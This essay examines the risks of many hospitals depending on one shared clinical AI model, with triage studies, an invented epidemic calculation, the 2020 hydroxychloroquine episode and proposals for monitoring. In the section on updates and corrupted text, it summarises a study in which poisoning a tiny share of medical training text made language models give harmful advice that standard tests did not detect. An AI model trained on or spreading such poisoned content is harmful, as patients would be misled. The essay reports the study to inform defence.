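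In February 2026, Epic opened Curiosity to researchers at organisations that contribute to Cosmos. Epic says it will evaluate each use separately before clinicians rely on the model in daily work. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe a newer version that has about four times as many parameters and also covers children. They write that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible, and call for tests in new settings and on local patients.

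### Comparing a patient with similar past patients

Best Care Choices is already in clinical use. It searches Cosmos for past patients who resemble the current one medically and demographically. The doctor can see how common the suspected diagnosis was among them, whether another diagnosis was more common with the same symptoms, and how the patients fared on different treatments. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that early users sometimes found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient.

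That conclusion is risky because doctors do not choose treatments at random. Suppose 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover on either of two drugs. If doctors give drug A to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, 82% of its patients recover. If they give drug B to 20 mild and 80 severe cases, only 58% do, which makes drug A look much better even though the two drugs work equally well.

Comparing only patients with equally severe disease would solve this problem, but the software can do that only if the records show how severe each case was. Otherwise, every hospital using the software gets the same misleading comparison. Curiosity would be a poor check on the software, because both draw on Cosmos.

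### The assistants doctors consult

OpenEvidence answers questions from doctors and other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with references to medical journals and guidelines. According to a study in the medical journal JAMA, reported in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, it had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Users asked an average of 39.5 questions each that June, or about 28 million in total. By October they were asking more than 42 million a month, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

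About 14% of doctors' questions to OpenEvidence were about diagnosis and 33% were about treatment. If the share for diagnosis was similar among all users, OpenEvidence answered roughly four million diagnostic questions in June. Many doctors used it outside their own field, where they are probably less able to spot a mistake. For example, about 70% of surgeons' questions were not about surgery.

Some of the company's claims are harder to accept. OpenEvidence says that a majority of US physicians use it daily. It also says that it has about 650,000 physician users, or 65% of the profession, so a majority would be at least 500,000. But the JAMA study found that only 556,200 physicians had used the service at all between January 2024 and June 2026, so nearly all of them would have to use it every day for the first claim to be true. The study relied on the company's data, and three of its authors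 worked for the company.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these assistants have in common. OpenEvidence says it uses its own specialised models, trained only on medical journals and medical data, and that another model sends each question to the most suitable one. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that many hospitals, by contrast, are introducing assistants built on general-purpose language models.

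Researchers disagree about whether general models or specialized clinical tools are better. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and a rival product from UpToDate. Part of the test used public questions whose answers the general models may have seen in training, but doctors also preferred the general models on 100 questions based on real queries. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence did best. The company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

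Even unrelated assistants may soon depend on the same records. NYU Langone is building OpenEvidence into its Epic software, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that can read Epic records, according to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* (2026). If Epic's software supplied an outdated drug list, both assistants could give the same wrong advice. The QRISK2 fault arose in a similar way, when record software put the wrong data into a sound formula.

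### Patients who ask ChatGPT about an emergency

Patients can consult a chatbot without a doctor checking the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says about 40 million people a day were using it within weeks. That figure more likely covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, since ChatGPT Health was so new.

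Researchers at Mount Sinai tested how well ChatGPT Health judged the urgency of 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of its answers to emergency cases. In one asthma case, its answer identified early signs that the patient's breathing was failing but still advised waiting.

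The figure of 51.6% comes from very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies. ChatGPT Health was given 16 versions of each and got 33 of the 64 wrong. The four cases covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes.

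Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered every case twice. The models underestimated the urgency in 8 of their 48 answers to the four emergencies. All eight errors were on the same asthma case, which described only the patient's symptoms and history. At least four of the six models got that case wrong, and 8 of the 12 answers to it were errors. ChatGPT Health got this case right but underestimated the urgency of the other asthma case, which included test results.

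The answer format also mattered. The original test required models to choose one of four levels of urgency. When the six models replied to patients' messages this way, they underestimated the urgency in 21% of their answers to emergencies. When they replied to the same messages in their own words, graders judged that half of their answers to emergencies underestimated the urgency. But all the answers judged too low advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24–48 hours".

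Other assistants do not necessarily fail as often. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence the Mount Sinai test and found that it erred on the safe side (*OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These rates are lower than those in the Mount Sinai test, but the questions were different, so they do not prove that chatbots have improved.

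### What one update or corrupted text could reach

A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Each day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them has an emergency, that makes 40,000 emergencies a day, and an update that made the advice too relaxed in one more of every 100 would affect 400 people a day. They would be spread across many countries, so probably no hospital would notice.

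The development of Curiosity shows how an improvement can cause a new fault. Nagarathnam and colleagues wanted the new version to process more of each patient's record at once. A method that had worked on smaller models made the larger one leave out the ends of hospital visits, which worsened its predictions of length of stay. They found the problem and switched methods. The finished version outperformed the old one on most of the tasks they compared, but its AUC for new cases of asthma was 1.7% lower. That difference may be due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at average performance would miss it.

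An update can also fix a weakness for everyone who uses a shared model. The first version of Curiosity sorted each blood test's results into ten groups of equal size, so the model could receive the same input for a slightly high result and a dangerously high one. The new version uses 30 groups, with finer divisions at the extremes. Its errors in predicting four blood test results were 18% to 46% smaller, although its larger size and other changes may also have helped.

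Corrupted training text can be harder to notice than a bad update. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced small amounts of a public text collection with false medical information and trained language models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the text made the models produce harmful medical statements more often. The corrupted models did as well as normal ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those scores would not have detected the corruption.

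The models in this experiment were far smaller than today's leading assistants, whose developers may filter their training data more carefully. But different companies' training data overlap, so the same false text could enter several base models. Alber and colleagues also built a program that checked models' answers against a database of established medical facts, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content.

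### What one strong model can improve

The most direct benefit of sharing a good model is that every hospital can use it, including those with too few patients or specialists to build their own. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes one Epic model used at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The model, older and simpler than Curiosity, estimates which patients are getting worse and automatically alerts an emergency team. Among high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Other changes at the hospitals may have contributed, and the benefit came from the emergency teams as well as the model.

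Where doctors are scarce, the alternative to a shared model may be no second opinion at all. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with an assistant based on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients fared afterwards, and OpenAI took part in it. Even if all the clinics shared the model's remaining errors, their patients could still be better off than without it.

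Models pretrained on many patients' records may also cope better with dataset shift. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients and used them to predict outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission. On tasks where accuracy declined over time, the AUC of the best type of foundation model fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a simpler model. Pretraining on more patients made the models more robust. A hospital worried about gradual changes in its patients therefore has a good reason to choose a large shared model. The advantage may not extend to a new disease, because the pretraining records contain no cases of it.

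## A new epidemic when most hospitals use one model

No country has yet faced a new epidemic while most of its hospitals relied on one diagnostic model. In a hypothetical example, hospitals make the same number of wrong diagnoses on average whether they share one system or use several. But a shared system concentrates the errors in rare, very large failures, which do more harm if the health service can cope with thousands of mistakes but not with a hundred thousand.

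### A hypothetical epidemic

The numbers in this example are invented. A new disease looks like a known type of pneumonia but needs different treatment, and 200,000 people go to hospital with it in one wave. The hospitals rely on AI for the diagnosis. Each AI system has a 10% chance of giving 60% of its patients the wrong diagnosis and a 90% chance of making no mistakes.

A wrong diagnosis sends a patient to the wrong ward or puts them on the wrong drug. The health service can cope with up to 30,000 such patients, because staff notice that these patients are getting worse, repeat the tests and find them another bed. Beyond that number, spare staff and beds run out, which causes further harm.

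If every hospital uses the same system, there is a 10% chance of 120,000 wrong diagnoses (60% of 200,000), which is 90,000 more than the health service can handle. On average, that is 12,000 wrong diagnoses (10% of 120,000) and 9,000 patients beyond capacity (10% of 90,000).

Now suppose the hospitals use ten systems equally, and the systems fail independently. Each has 20,000 patients and misdiagnoses 12,000 of them if it misreads the disease. On average one of the ten does so, which again makes 12,000 wrong diagnoses. But the health service can absorb the errors of two faulty systems, so patients exceed its capacity only if at least three fail. The chance that exactly k systems fail is:

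P(k) = (number of ways to choose k systems from ten) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Multiplying each chance by the number of patients beyond capacity gives the last column of this table.

| Systems that misread the disease | Chance | Wrong diagnoses | Beyond capacity | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 36,000 | 6,000 | 344 |
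| 4 | 1.1% | 48,000 | 18,000 | 201 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 60,000 | 30,000 | 45 |
| 6 or more | 0.015% | 72,000 or more | 42,000 or more | 6 |

With ten systems, the average number of patients beyond capacity is about 600, compared with 9,000 for the single system. The chance that at least one system fails rises from 10% to 65%, but the chance that most of them fail together is only 0.015%, or about 1 in 7,000.

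The whole advantage of ten systems comes from the capacity limit. If the health service could absorb only 5,000 misdirected patients, the average number beyond capacity would be 11,500 with one system and about 8,700 with ten. If it could absorb none, the average would be 12,000 in both cases.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the ten systems share a base model that accounts for half of each system's 10% risk. The base model then has a 5% chance of misreading the disease and causing all ten systems to fail, which adds 4,500 patients beyond capacity on average (5% of 90,000). Separate faults add about 90 more, for a total of about 4,600. Sharing half the risk therefore removes about half the benefit of having ten systems.

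A single model could also be better than the ten it replaces. If its chance of misreading the disease is only 1%, the averages fall to 1,200 wrong diagnoses and 900 patients beyond capacity. That is 10,800 fewer wrong diagnoses than with ten independent systems, but 300 more patients beyond capacity. Most health services would probably prefer this result. To match the ten independent systems on patients beyond capacity, the single model's chance of misreading the disease would have to be below about 0.7%. To match ten systems that share a base, it would only have to be below about 5%.

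The example also assumes that hospitals can share their spare capacity. Suppose instead that each of the ten systems serves one region, and that each region can absorb 3,000 misdirected patients without help from the others. A region whose system fails has 12,000 wrong diagnoses, 9,000 more than it can absorb. On average one region's system fails, so the average excess is 9,000, the same as with one national system.

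| Arrangement | Average wrong diagnoses | Average beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One system, 10% risk | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Ten independent systems | 12,000 | 600 |
| Ten systems, half the risk from a shared base | 12,000 | 4,600 |
| One system, 1% risk | 1,200 | 900 |
| Ten independent systems, one per region, no shared capacity | 12,000 | 9,000 |

A country whose regions each buy from a different supplier may therefore gain little protection unless staff, drugs and patients can move between regions. Using several systems within each region would work better.

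### Does harm rise sharply when hospitals are full?

Evidence from COVID-19 suggests that hospital strain increases deaths, at least among patients with the epidemic disease. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) compared US intensive-care occupancy with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Its statistical model predicted 12,000 excess deaths two weeks after occupancy reached 75% nationwide, and 80,000 after it passed 100%. An increase of a third in occupancy was therefore associated with more than six times as many excess deaths.

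Full wards did not necessarily cause all the extra deaths. Intensive care fills up when many people are very ill, and many of them would die even with enough beds. French and colleagues describe occupancy as a marker of wider problems, such as cancelled services and people avoiding hospital.

*Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* instead estimated only the COVID-19 deaths that a lack of beds would cause in England between December 2020 and April 2021. It estimated none in its optimistic scenario and between 49,178 and 103,735 in its pessimistic one. The capacity limit is an assumption of the model, so the results illustrate its effect but are not evidence that it exists.

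England did not appear to exceed its national capacity that winter. But *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* reports that many hospitals were overwhelmed, and that almost a third of English hospitals had filled all their ventilator beds in the first wave, including the extra ones they had created. Spare capacity elsewhere in the country does not necessarily help a full hospital, so the regional version of the example may be more realistic than the national one.

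Studies of individual patients found smaller effects than the national models. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* covers 8,516 COVID-19 patients at 88 US hospitals for military veterans. Patients treated in intensive care when demand was at its peak had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* covers 144 Austrian intensive-care units. Occupancy above 100% was associated with an 18% higher risk of death in 2020–2022, but with no significant increase over 2013–2022 as a whole.

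Patients with other illnesses may be less affected. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* found that as Canadian hospitals in Ontario and Alberta filled with COVID-19 patients, deaths among those patients rose, but deaths among patients with five other conditions did not change significantly. The sharp limit of 30,000 is therefore a simplification. Even if harm rose steeply but gradually, one failure affecting 120,000 patients would still be worse than ten separate failures affecting 12,000 each.

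### How likely is a model to misread a new disease?

The 10% risk in the example is a guess. A good test would give a model the first case reports of a disease that appeared after the model was trained. *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on early reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika, but developers trained these models years after all three diseases had become well known. A model that recognises COVID-19 in a report from January 2020 may be drawing on what doctors learned later.

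Researchers can also remove a known disease from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on hospital notes, then tested them on types of disease left out of the fine-tuning data. Those diseases probably still appeared in the pretraining data of the base models, such as Llama. The study covered heart, liver and hormonal diseases, not infections.

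*Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on a task closer to the decisions doctors face early in an outbreak. The task was to identify which patients had a viral infection, using records from first visits to four hospitals in Nigeria. That judgment affects whether staff isolate a patient, order scarce tests or prescribe antibiotics. None of the models did better than guessing when given only the patient's details.

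A random forest, a much simpler program that combines many decision trees, was right 79% of the time. A program that always answered "non-viral" would have been right 74% of the time, because only 26% of the patients had a confirmed viral infection. The forest's AUC of 0.84 is better evidence that it could distinguish viral from non-viral cases. The doctors' first suspicions were right in 55% of cases, although they had recorded only one guess.

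Two of the findings are especially worrying if a disease is new. Luebbert and colleagues told the language models to answer "unknown" if they lacked enough information, but the models rarely did. When the researchers gave them the random forest's predictions, the models sometimes rejected them and did worse than the forest alone. However, the diseases were familiar, with hepatitis B especially common, and the researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

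In a new epidemic, a model also needs to keep several explanations open. A 2026 study led by Arya Rao found that language models were good at reaching a final diagnosis but worse at listing possible diagnoses, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026). Every model failed to give an adequate list in more than 80% of cases, according to Labmate Online's *LLMs fall short in differential diagnosis if in initial low-data clinical consultations*. A model that settles early on ordinary pneumonia would make the mistake in the example.

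Doctors make this mistake too. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* notes that mpox can look like chickenpox, shingles, herpes or syphilis. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that on emergency cases with little information, OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors. A hospital could reasonably prefer such a model for known diseases, but the result does not show how well it would diagnose an unknown one.

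None of these tests provides a figure to replace the 10%. But a new disease is missing from the training data of every system built before it appeared, so different systems are likely to mistake it for the same known disease. The example in which ten systems share half their risk is therefore more realistic than the one in which they are independent, and the true share could be higher than half.

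### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out the consequences of the wrong diagnoses. If a shared system mistakes the new disease for ordinary pneumonia, it may recommend the same antibiotic for 120,000 people within a few weeks. The drug could then run out for patients who need it. With ten systems, a failure in one of them would lead to only 12,000 such prescriptions.

Misdiagnosed patients can also infect others if staff do not isolate them. Suppose each one infects an average of 0.2 more people who need hospital care than an isolated patient would. If the system misdiagnoses 60% of these new patients too, the wave grows from 200,000 to about 227,000 (200,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.2)), and wrong diagnoses rise from 120,000 to about 136,000.

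The example also leaves out the chance that staff discover the fault. If only one of ten systems misreads the disease, hospitals using the other nine diagnose similar patients correctly, and a doctor who compares cases with a colleague at one of them may notice the difference. Comparing cases this way won't reveal the fault if every hospital uses the faulty system.

### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

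Doctors can also make the same mistake without sharing a model, as happened with hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In early March 2020 it attracted wide attention as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and President Trump repeatedly promoted it, although nobody had tested it in suitable trials. Later evidence indicated that its benefits for COVID-19 did not outweigh its risks, which include dangerous heart rhythms.

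Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty Following Initial Reports*, counted US pharmacy prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine. Hydroxychloroquine made up about 99% of them. The table gives the number of prescriptions for patients who had received neither drug in the previous year.

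| Prescriber | March 2019 | March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who often prescribe the drugs | 19,458 | 38,108 | 22,430 | 17,523 |
| Primary care or unspecified | 10,350 | 108,705 | 67,055 | 17,766 |
| Other specialists | 929 | 75,569 | 16,699 | 2,248 |
| Total | 30,737 | 222,382 | 106,184 | 37,537 |

Specialists who rarely prescribed the drugs, such as eye doctors and anaesthetists, wrote 81 times as many new prescriptions in March 2020 as a year earlier. Men's share of new prescriptions rose from 19% to 42%, although the autoimmune diseases that the drugs normally treat mostly affect women. The data do not include the reason for each prescription.

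This was a correlated error on a national scale, and the roughly 190,000 extra new prescriptions in March exceed the 120,000 wrong diagnoses in the example. But most doctors wrote none of these extra prescriptions. Even if each had come from a different doctor, fewer than one in five of the roughly one million US physicians would have been involved, whereas a faulty shared model could influence nearly all of them.

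New prescriptions only partly explain the shortage that followed. Repeat prescriptions and switches between products accounted for 45% of the total increase in March, probably in part because existing patients were stocking up. *Outpatient hydroxychloroquine prescribing at a large academic health system* reports that prescriptions at Stanford's clinics more than doubled that month. But of 187 written in the last week of March, 169 were for patients already taking the drug and only two were for COVID-19. *Changes in dispensing of medicines proposed for re-purposing* estimates that existing users accounted for 78% of the March increase in Australia. A shared model's wrong prescriptions could likewise frighten other patients into buying more than they need.

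The US Food and Drug Administration listed both drugs as in shortage on 31 March (*Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, 2020). In Canada, increased demand caused a shortage of one manufacturer's product from 19 March to 23 April (healthproductshortages.ca, *Drug Shortage Report for APO-HYDROXYQUINE*, 2020). *Influence of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Management and on Healthcare Delivery*, a review of studies from several countries, found that between 16% and 69% of patients with rheumatic diseases had trouble getting hydroxychloroquine.

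Scherlinger, Zein and colleagues (2022), in *Difficulties and Psychological Impact of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in Patients*, surveyed people with lupus in France. Of 389 who took hydroxychloroquine, 98 had difficulty getting it and 57 had to stop, half of them for a week or less. Those who stopped were no more likely to report a lupus flare-up. The drug stays in the body for weeks, and a national decree reserved supplies for patients with autoimmune diseases. Scherlinger and colleagues believe the shortage could have been catastrophic without the decree.

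### One correction for every hospital

One correction to a shared model can reach every hospital at once. Suppose the 200,000 patients arrive evenly over ten weeks. A faulty shared system then misdiagnoses 12,000 a week, and the total reaches the health service's limit of 30,000 after two and a half weeks. If the developer repairs the system before then, the total stays within the limit.

Repairing the shared model even after three weeks makes a large difference. A failure would then cause 36,000 wrong diagnoses and leave 6,000 patients beyond capacity, so with a 10% chance of failure the averages are 3,600 and 600. Ten independent systems that nobody repairs also average 600 patients beyond capacity, but they average 12,000 wrong diagnoses. If their developers also repaired them within three weeks, there would almost never be any patients beyond capacity, so sharing a model is better only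 if it makes repair faster or failure less likely.

Sharing one model may well make repair faster. With ten systems, an average of one would need repair in each epidemic, compared with 0.1 with a single system, and some developers might be slow. Vipra and Korinek report a similar argument from AI safety researchers, that a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

Three weeks is a short time, however. Michigan Medicine took three to four weeks to pause its sepsis alerts in 2020, and repairing the QRISK2 calculator took about two months. An epidemic that starts slowly allows more time. If cases doubled every week for ten weeks, the health service would reach its limit at the end of the eighth week. But fewer than 3,000 patients would arrive in the first four weeks, so staff would have few cases to help them notice the problem.

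The hydroxychloroquine episode suggests that many separate prescribers can also correct a mistake fairly quickly. Monthly US prescriptions fell by half between March and April, although the FDA did not warn against the drugs until 24 April. Sweden had a national rule, and *A temporary regulation to manage an impending shortage* shows that prescriptions in Stockholm were back to normal by late April. The United States, where restrictions varied between states, took until May. The difference is weak evidence for central control, because the countries differed in many other ways.

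A central correction can also be wrong. The FDA authorised emergency use of the drugs for hospital patients with COVID-19 on 28 March, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2020), and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. If the developer of a shared model had added the March advice, every hospital using it would have received the same mistake. Doctors who doubted the advice in 2020 could decline to follow it, which may be harder when it comes from software they use for every patient.

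### Finding a new disease in pooled records

Pooled data may reveal an epidemic before any single hospital notices it. Suppose each of 50 hospitals normally sees four patients a day with unexplained pneumonia, and a new disease adds one more. Random variation at each hospital is about two patients a day, so one extra patient looks like chance. Across all 50 hospitals, the usual total is 200 and random variation is about 14, so 50 extra patients stand out.

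*Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that searches patient records for such signals. One system, trained on data from more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016, looks for groups of patients whose complaints do not fit any familiar pattern. When researchers later ran it on records from the start of the pandemic, it identified early clusters of COVID-19. Another system compares each day's symptoms with those of the previous 60 days and warns after several unusual days in a row. In a test on past records, it found an outbreak of enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus.

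These results come from looking back at known outbreaks, so they do not show how many false warnings the software would give in daily use. They also do not depend on a shared diagnostic model. Hospitals can get the benefit of pooling their records in one surveillance system while using different diagnostic systems to avoid concentrating their errors.

A shared diagnostic model could even weaken the surveillance. If it labels 60% of the new patients as having ordinary pneumonia, the 50 extra unexplained cases a day become 20, which is close to the random variation of 14. The other 30 are added to the ordinary pneumonia cases, where a winter increase might hide them. Martinez and colleagues describe a related error in software that searches for pneumonia cases. The software became less precise at a second health system, partly because some discharge summaries discussed an initial diagnosis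 that turned out to be wrong.

The New York system would be less vulnerable because it uses the complaints that staff record when patients arrive, not the diagnosis. A health service that relies on a shared model therefore has good reason to base its surveillance on recorded symptoms and test results, and to keep the model from rewriting those records.

Wrong diagnoses can also affect later models. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, cite research in which repeated training on AI-generated data irreversibly damaged models, an effect known as model collapse. They also suggest that bias could grow as it passes through the stages of building a dataset, though they present this as a way to think about the risk, not as an established effect.

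In the epidemic example, mislabelled records are a more immediate danger. If the shared system fails, 120,000 of the 200,000 records of the new disease have the wrong diagnosis. A model trained on them would probably classify these patients as having ordinary pneumonia, because that is the most common label. If only one of ten systems fails, 12,000 records (6%) are wrong, and the correct label is still by far the most common. Developers could fix the labels with later laboratory results, but only for patients who had a test.

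Accurate records would let developers update a shared model quickly. Martinez and colleagues describe Med-MLLM, a model pretrained on medical images and text. With very few labelled examples, it performed well on COVID-19 tasks, including on data from the then-new Omicron variant. Omicron was a new form of a known disease, so this was an easier test than an unknown disease would be. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred reliable diagnoses early in an epidemic could be more useful than 200,000 records labelled by a faulty model.

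## Detecting, stopping and replacing a faulty shared model

ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, reports that the United States has no central system for tracking how often medical AI tools make mistakes or how often those mistakes reach patients. A hospital may therefore not learn that others using the same model have the same problem. Even after someone finds the fault, switching the model off can harm patients if staff depend on it.

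### A plan borrowed from epidemic control

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes that health services prepare for faulty AI much as they prepare for epidemics. The plan covers widely used systems that affect important decisions, not small local tools.

| Stage | Who would have to act | Data they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Suppliers, hospital buyers and independent testers | Results from several unrelated hospitals, for each group of patients |
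| Surveillance | Hospitals and a coordinating body, such as a public health institute | Comparable error rates, staff reports, model versions and alarm thresholds |
| Response | Hospital managers, the supplier and the coordinating body | Which patients each version affected, when it was in use and what happened to them |

Before a hospital starts using a model, testers would also check the hospital's scanners, file formats and labelling methods, since the pneumonia networks had learned to recognise hospitals from such details. Contracts would require suppliers to disclose changes and allow rollback to an earlier version. Large suppliers can afford this testing more easily than small ones, so strict requirements could leave hospitals with fewer models to choose from. The paper suggests shared testing facilities to make testing cheaper.

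To monitor a shared model, hospitals would keep patients' records and share only performance figures and incident reports. They would agree in advance on thresholds at which someone must audit or pause the model. The paper recommends starting with five to ten health systems that differ in their patients and resources.

The response would include repairing the model, finding the affected patients and sharing lessons with other hospitals. For faults that affect many hospitals, the paper suggests a body like the World Health Organization's outbreak network, which coordinates expert help.

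Measuring the harm would be difficult because investigators would need to know what would have happened without the fault. Epic's sepsis alarm missed 1,709 cases in the Michigan test, but in 1,030 of them the patient still received antibiotics on time. Counting every missed alert as harm would therefore greatly overestimate the harm. Counting only the other 679 would not be reliable either, since some of those patients might have been treated late even with an alert.

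Nobody has tested the plan in practice. Its thresholds still need setting, and its cost and legal basis are unclear.

### Why one hospital may miss the fault

Suppose an update causes a model to miss 15% of cases of a disease instead of 10%. Each hospital sees 20 patients with the disease a month, so it would expect three missed cases instead of two. To avoid frequent false alarms, the hospitals investigate only when misses reach a number that a sound model would reach in about 1% of months.

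| Hospitals pooling their results | Patients a month | Expected misses before and after the update | Misses that trigger an investigation | Monthly chance of an investigation after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 7% |
| 10 | 200 | 20 and 30 | 31 | 45% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200 and 300 | 232 | Over 99.9% |

A hospital working alone would take 15 months on average to start an investigation. Ten hospitals working together would take just over two months, and 100 would almost certainly need only one month. A pilot with five to ten health systems could therefore be slow to find a fault that affects an uncommon disease, although one health system may include many hospitals.

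The reports also need to name the model and its version. If only half of the 100 hospitals had installed the update, comparing the two halves would help identify the cause. If the fault were in a base model shared by several products, investigators would need to know which ones.

Monitoring for a rise in errors works only if hospitals later learn the correct diagnosis, which can take months. It also misses faults that were there from the start, because they cause no rise in errors. Finding them requires comparing the model's diagnoses with confirmed diagnoses or with those of another model.

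Monthly figures would also be too slow for the epidemic in the earlier example, where a faulty shared system exceeded the health service's limit after two and a half weeks. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) uses the term "learning lag" for when organisations use or develop a system faster than they can learn from its surprises. That lag would be much more dangerous in a new epidemic.

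### Reporting errors to ECRI

Staff reports can reveal a fault sooner than monthly statistics. Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices, and in August 2026 it added a route for AI errors. Staff can report a mistake that reached a patient or one that somebody caught in time. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, ECRI warns manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators. ECRI had begun receiving AI reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

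The network can connect similar reports from hospitals that have no contact with one another, but staff first have to recognise that something went wrong. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% said that in the past year they had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small to estimate how common such errors are, but it suggests that many of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether their tools are making mistakes.

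Staff also leave many known problems unreported. US government inspectors found that about half of patient safety events go unreported, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). Suppose a shared model causes 1,000 wrong diagnoses. If staff recognise a tenth of them as errors, suspect the AI in half of those and report half of their suspicions, ECRI receives 25 reports. That could be enough to start an investigation if staff name the same model in all of them. But ECRI could not calculate an error rate from the reports, because it would not know how many patients the model had assessed or how many errors staff had missed.

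AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, warns that hospitals' incident systems may miss AI errors because the model's answers can look plausible. It recommends adding AI categories to incident forms and comparing a tool's results at each hospital with the figures its supplier reported.

ECRI will soon also collect performance data directly, under a contract with the FDA to monitor AI medical devices at hospitals across the country, which it announced in December 2026 (*FDA awards ECRI contract to monitor real-world performance*, 2026). ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results online and test some devices itself. This is the closest existing project to the surveillance in the preparedness plan. However, ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and the contract covers medical devices, a category that excludes much of the AI that doctors and patients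 consult.

### What current rules cover

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices. It judges whether each one is safe and effective for its intended use, but doesn't consider how many hospitals will depend on the same model. US law exempts software that advises doctors from device regulation if they can review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals as decision-support software without FDA clearance, which left oversight to the hospitals, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) points out that general chatbots aren't regulated as medical devices either. A chatbot that millions of people consult can therefore face less medical scrutiny than a program that reads scans at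 ten hospitals.

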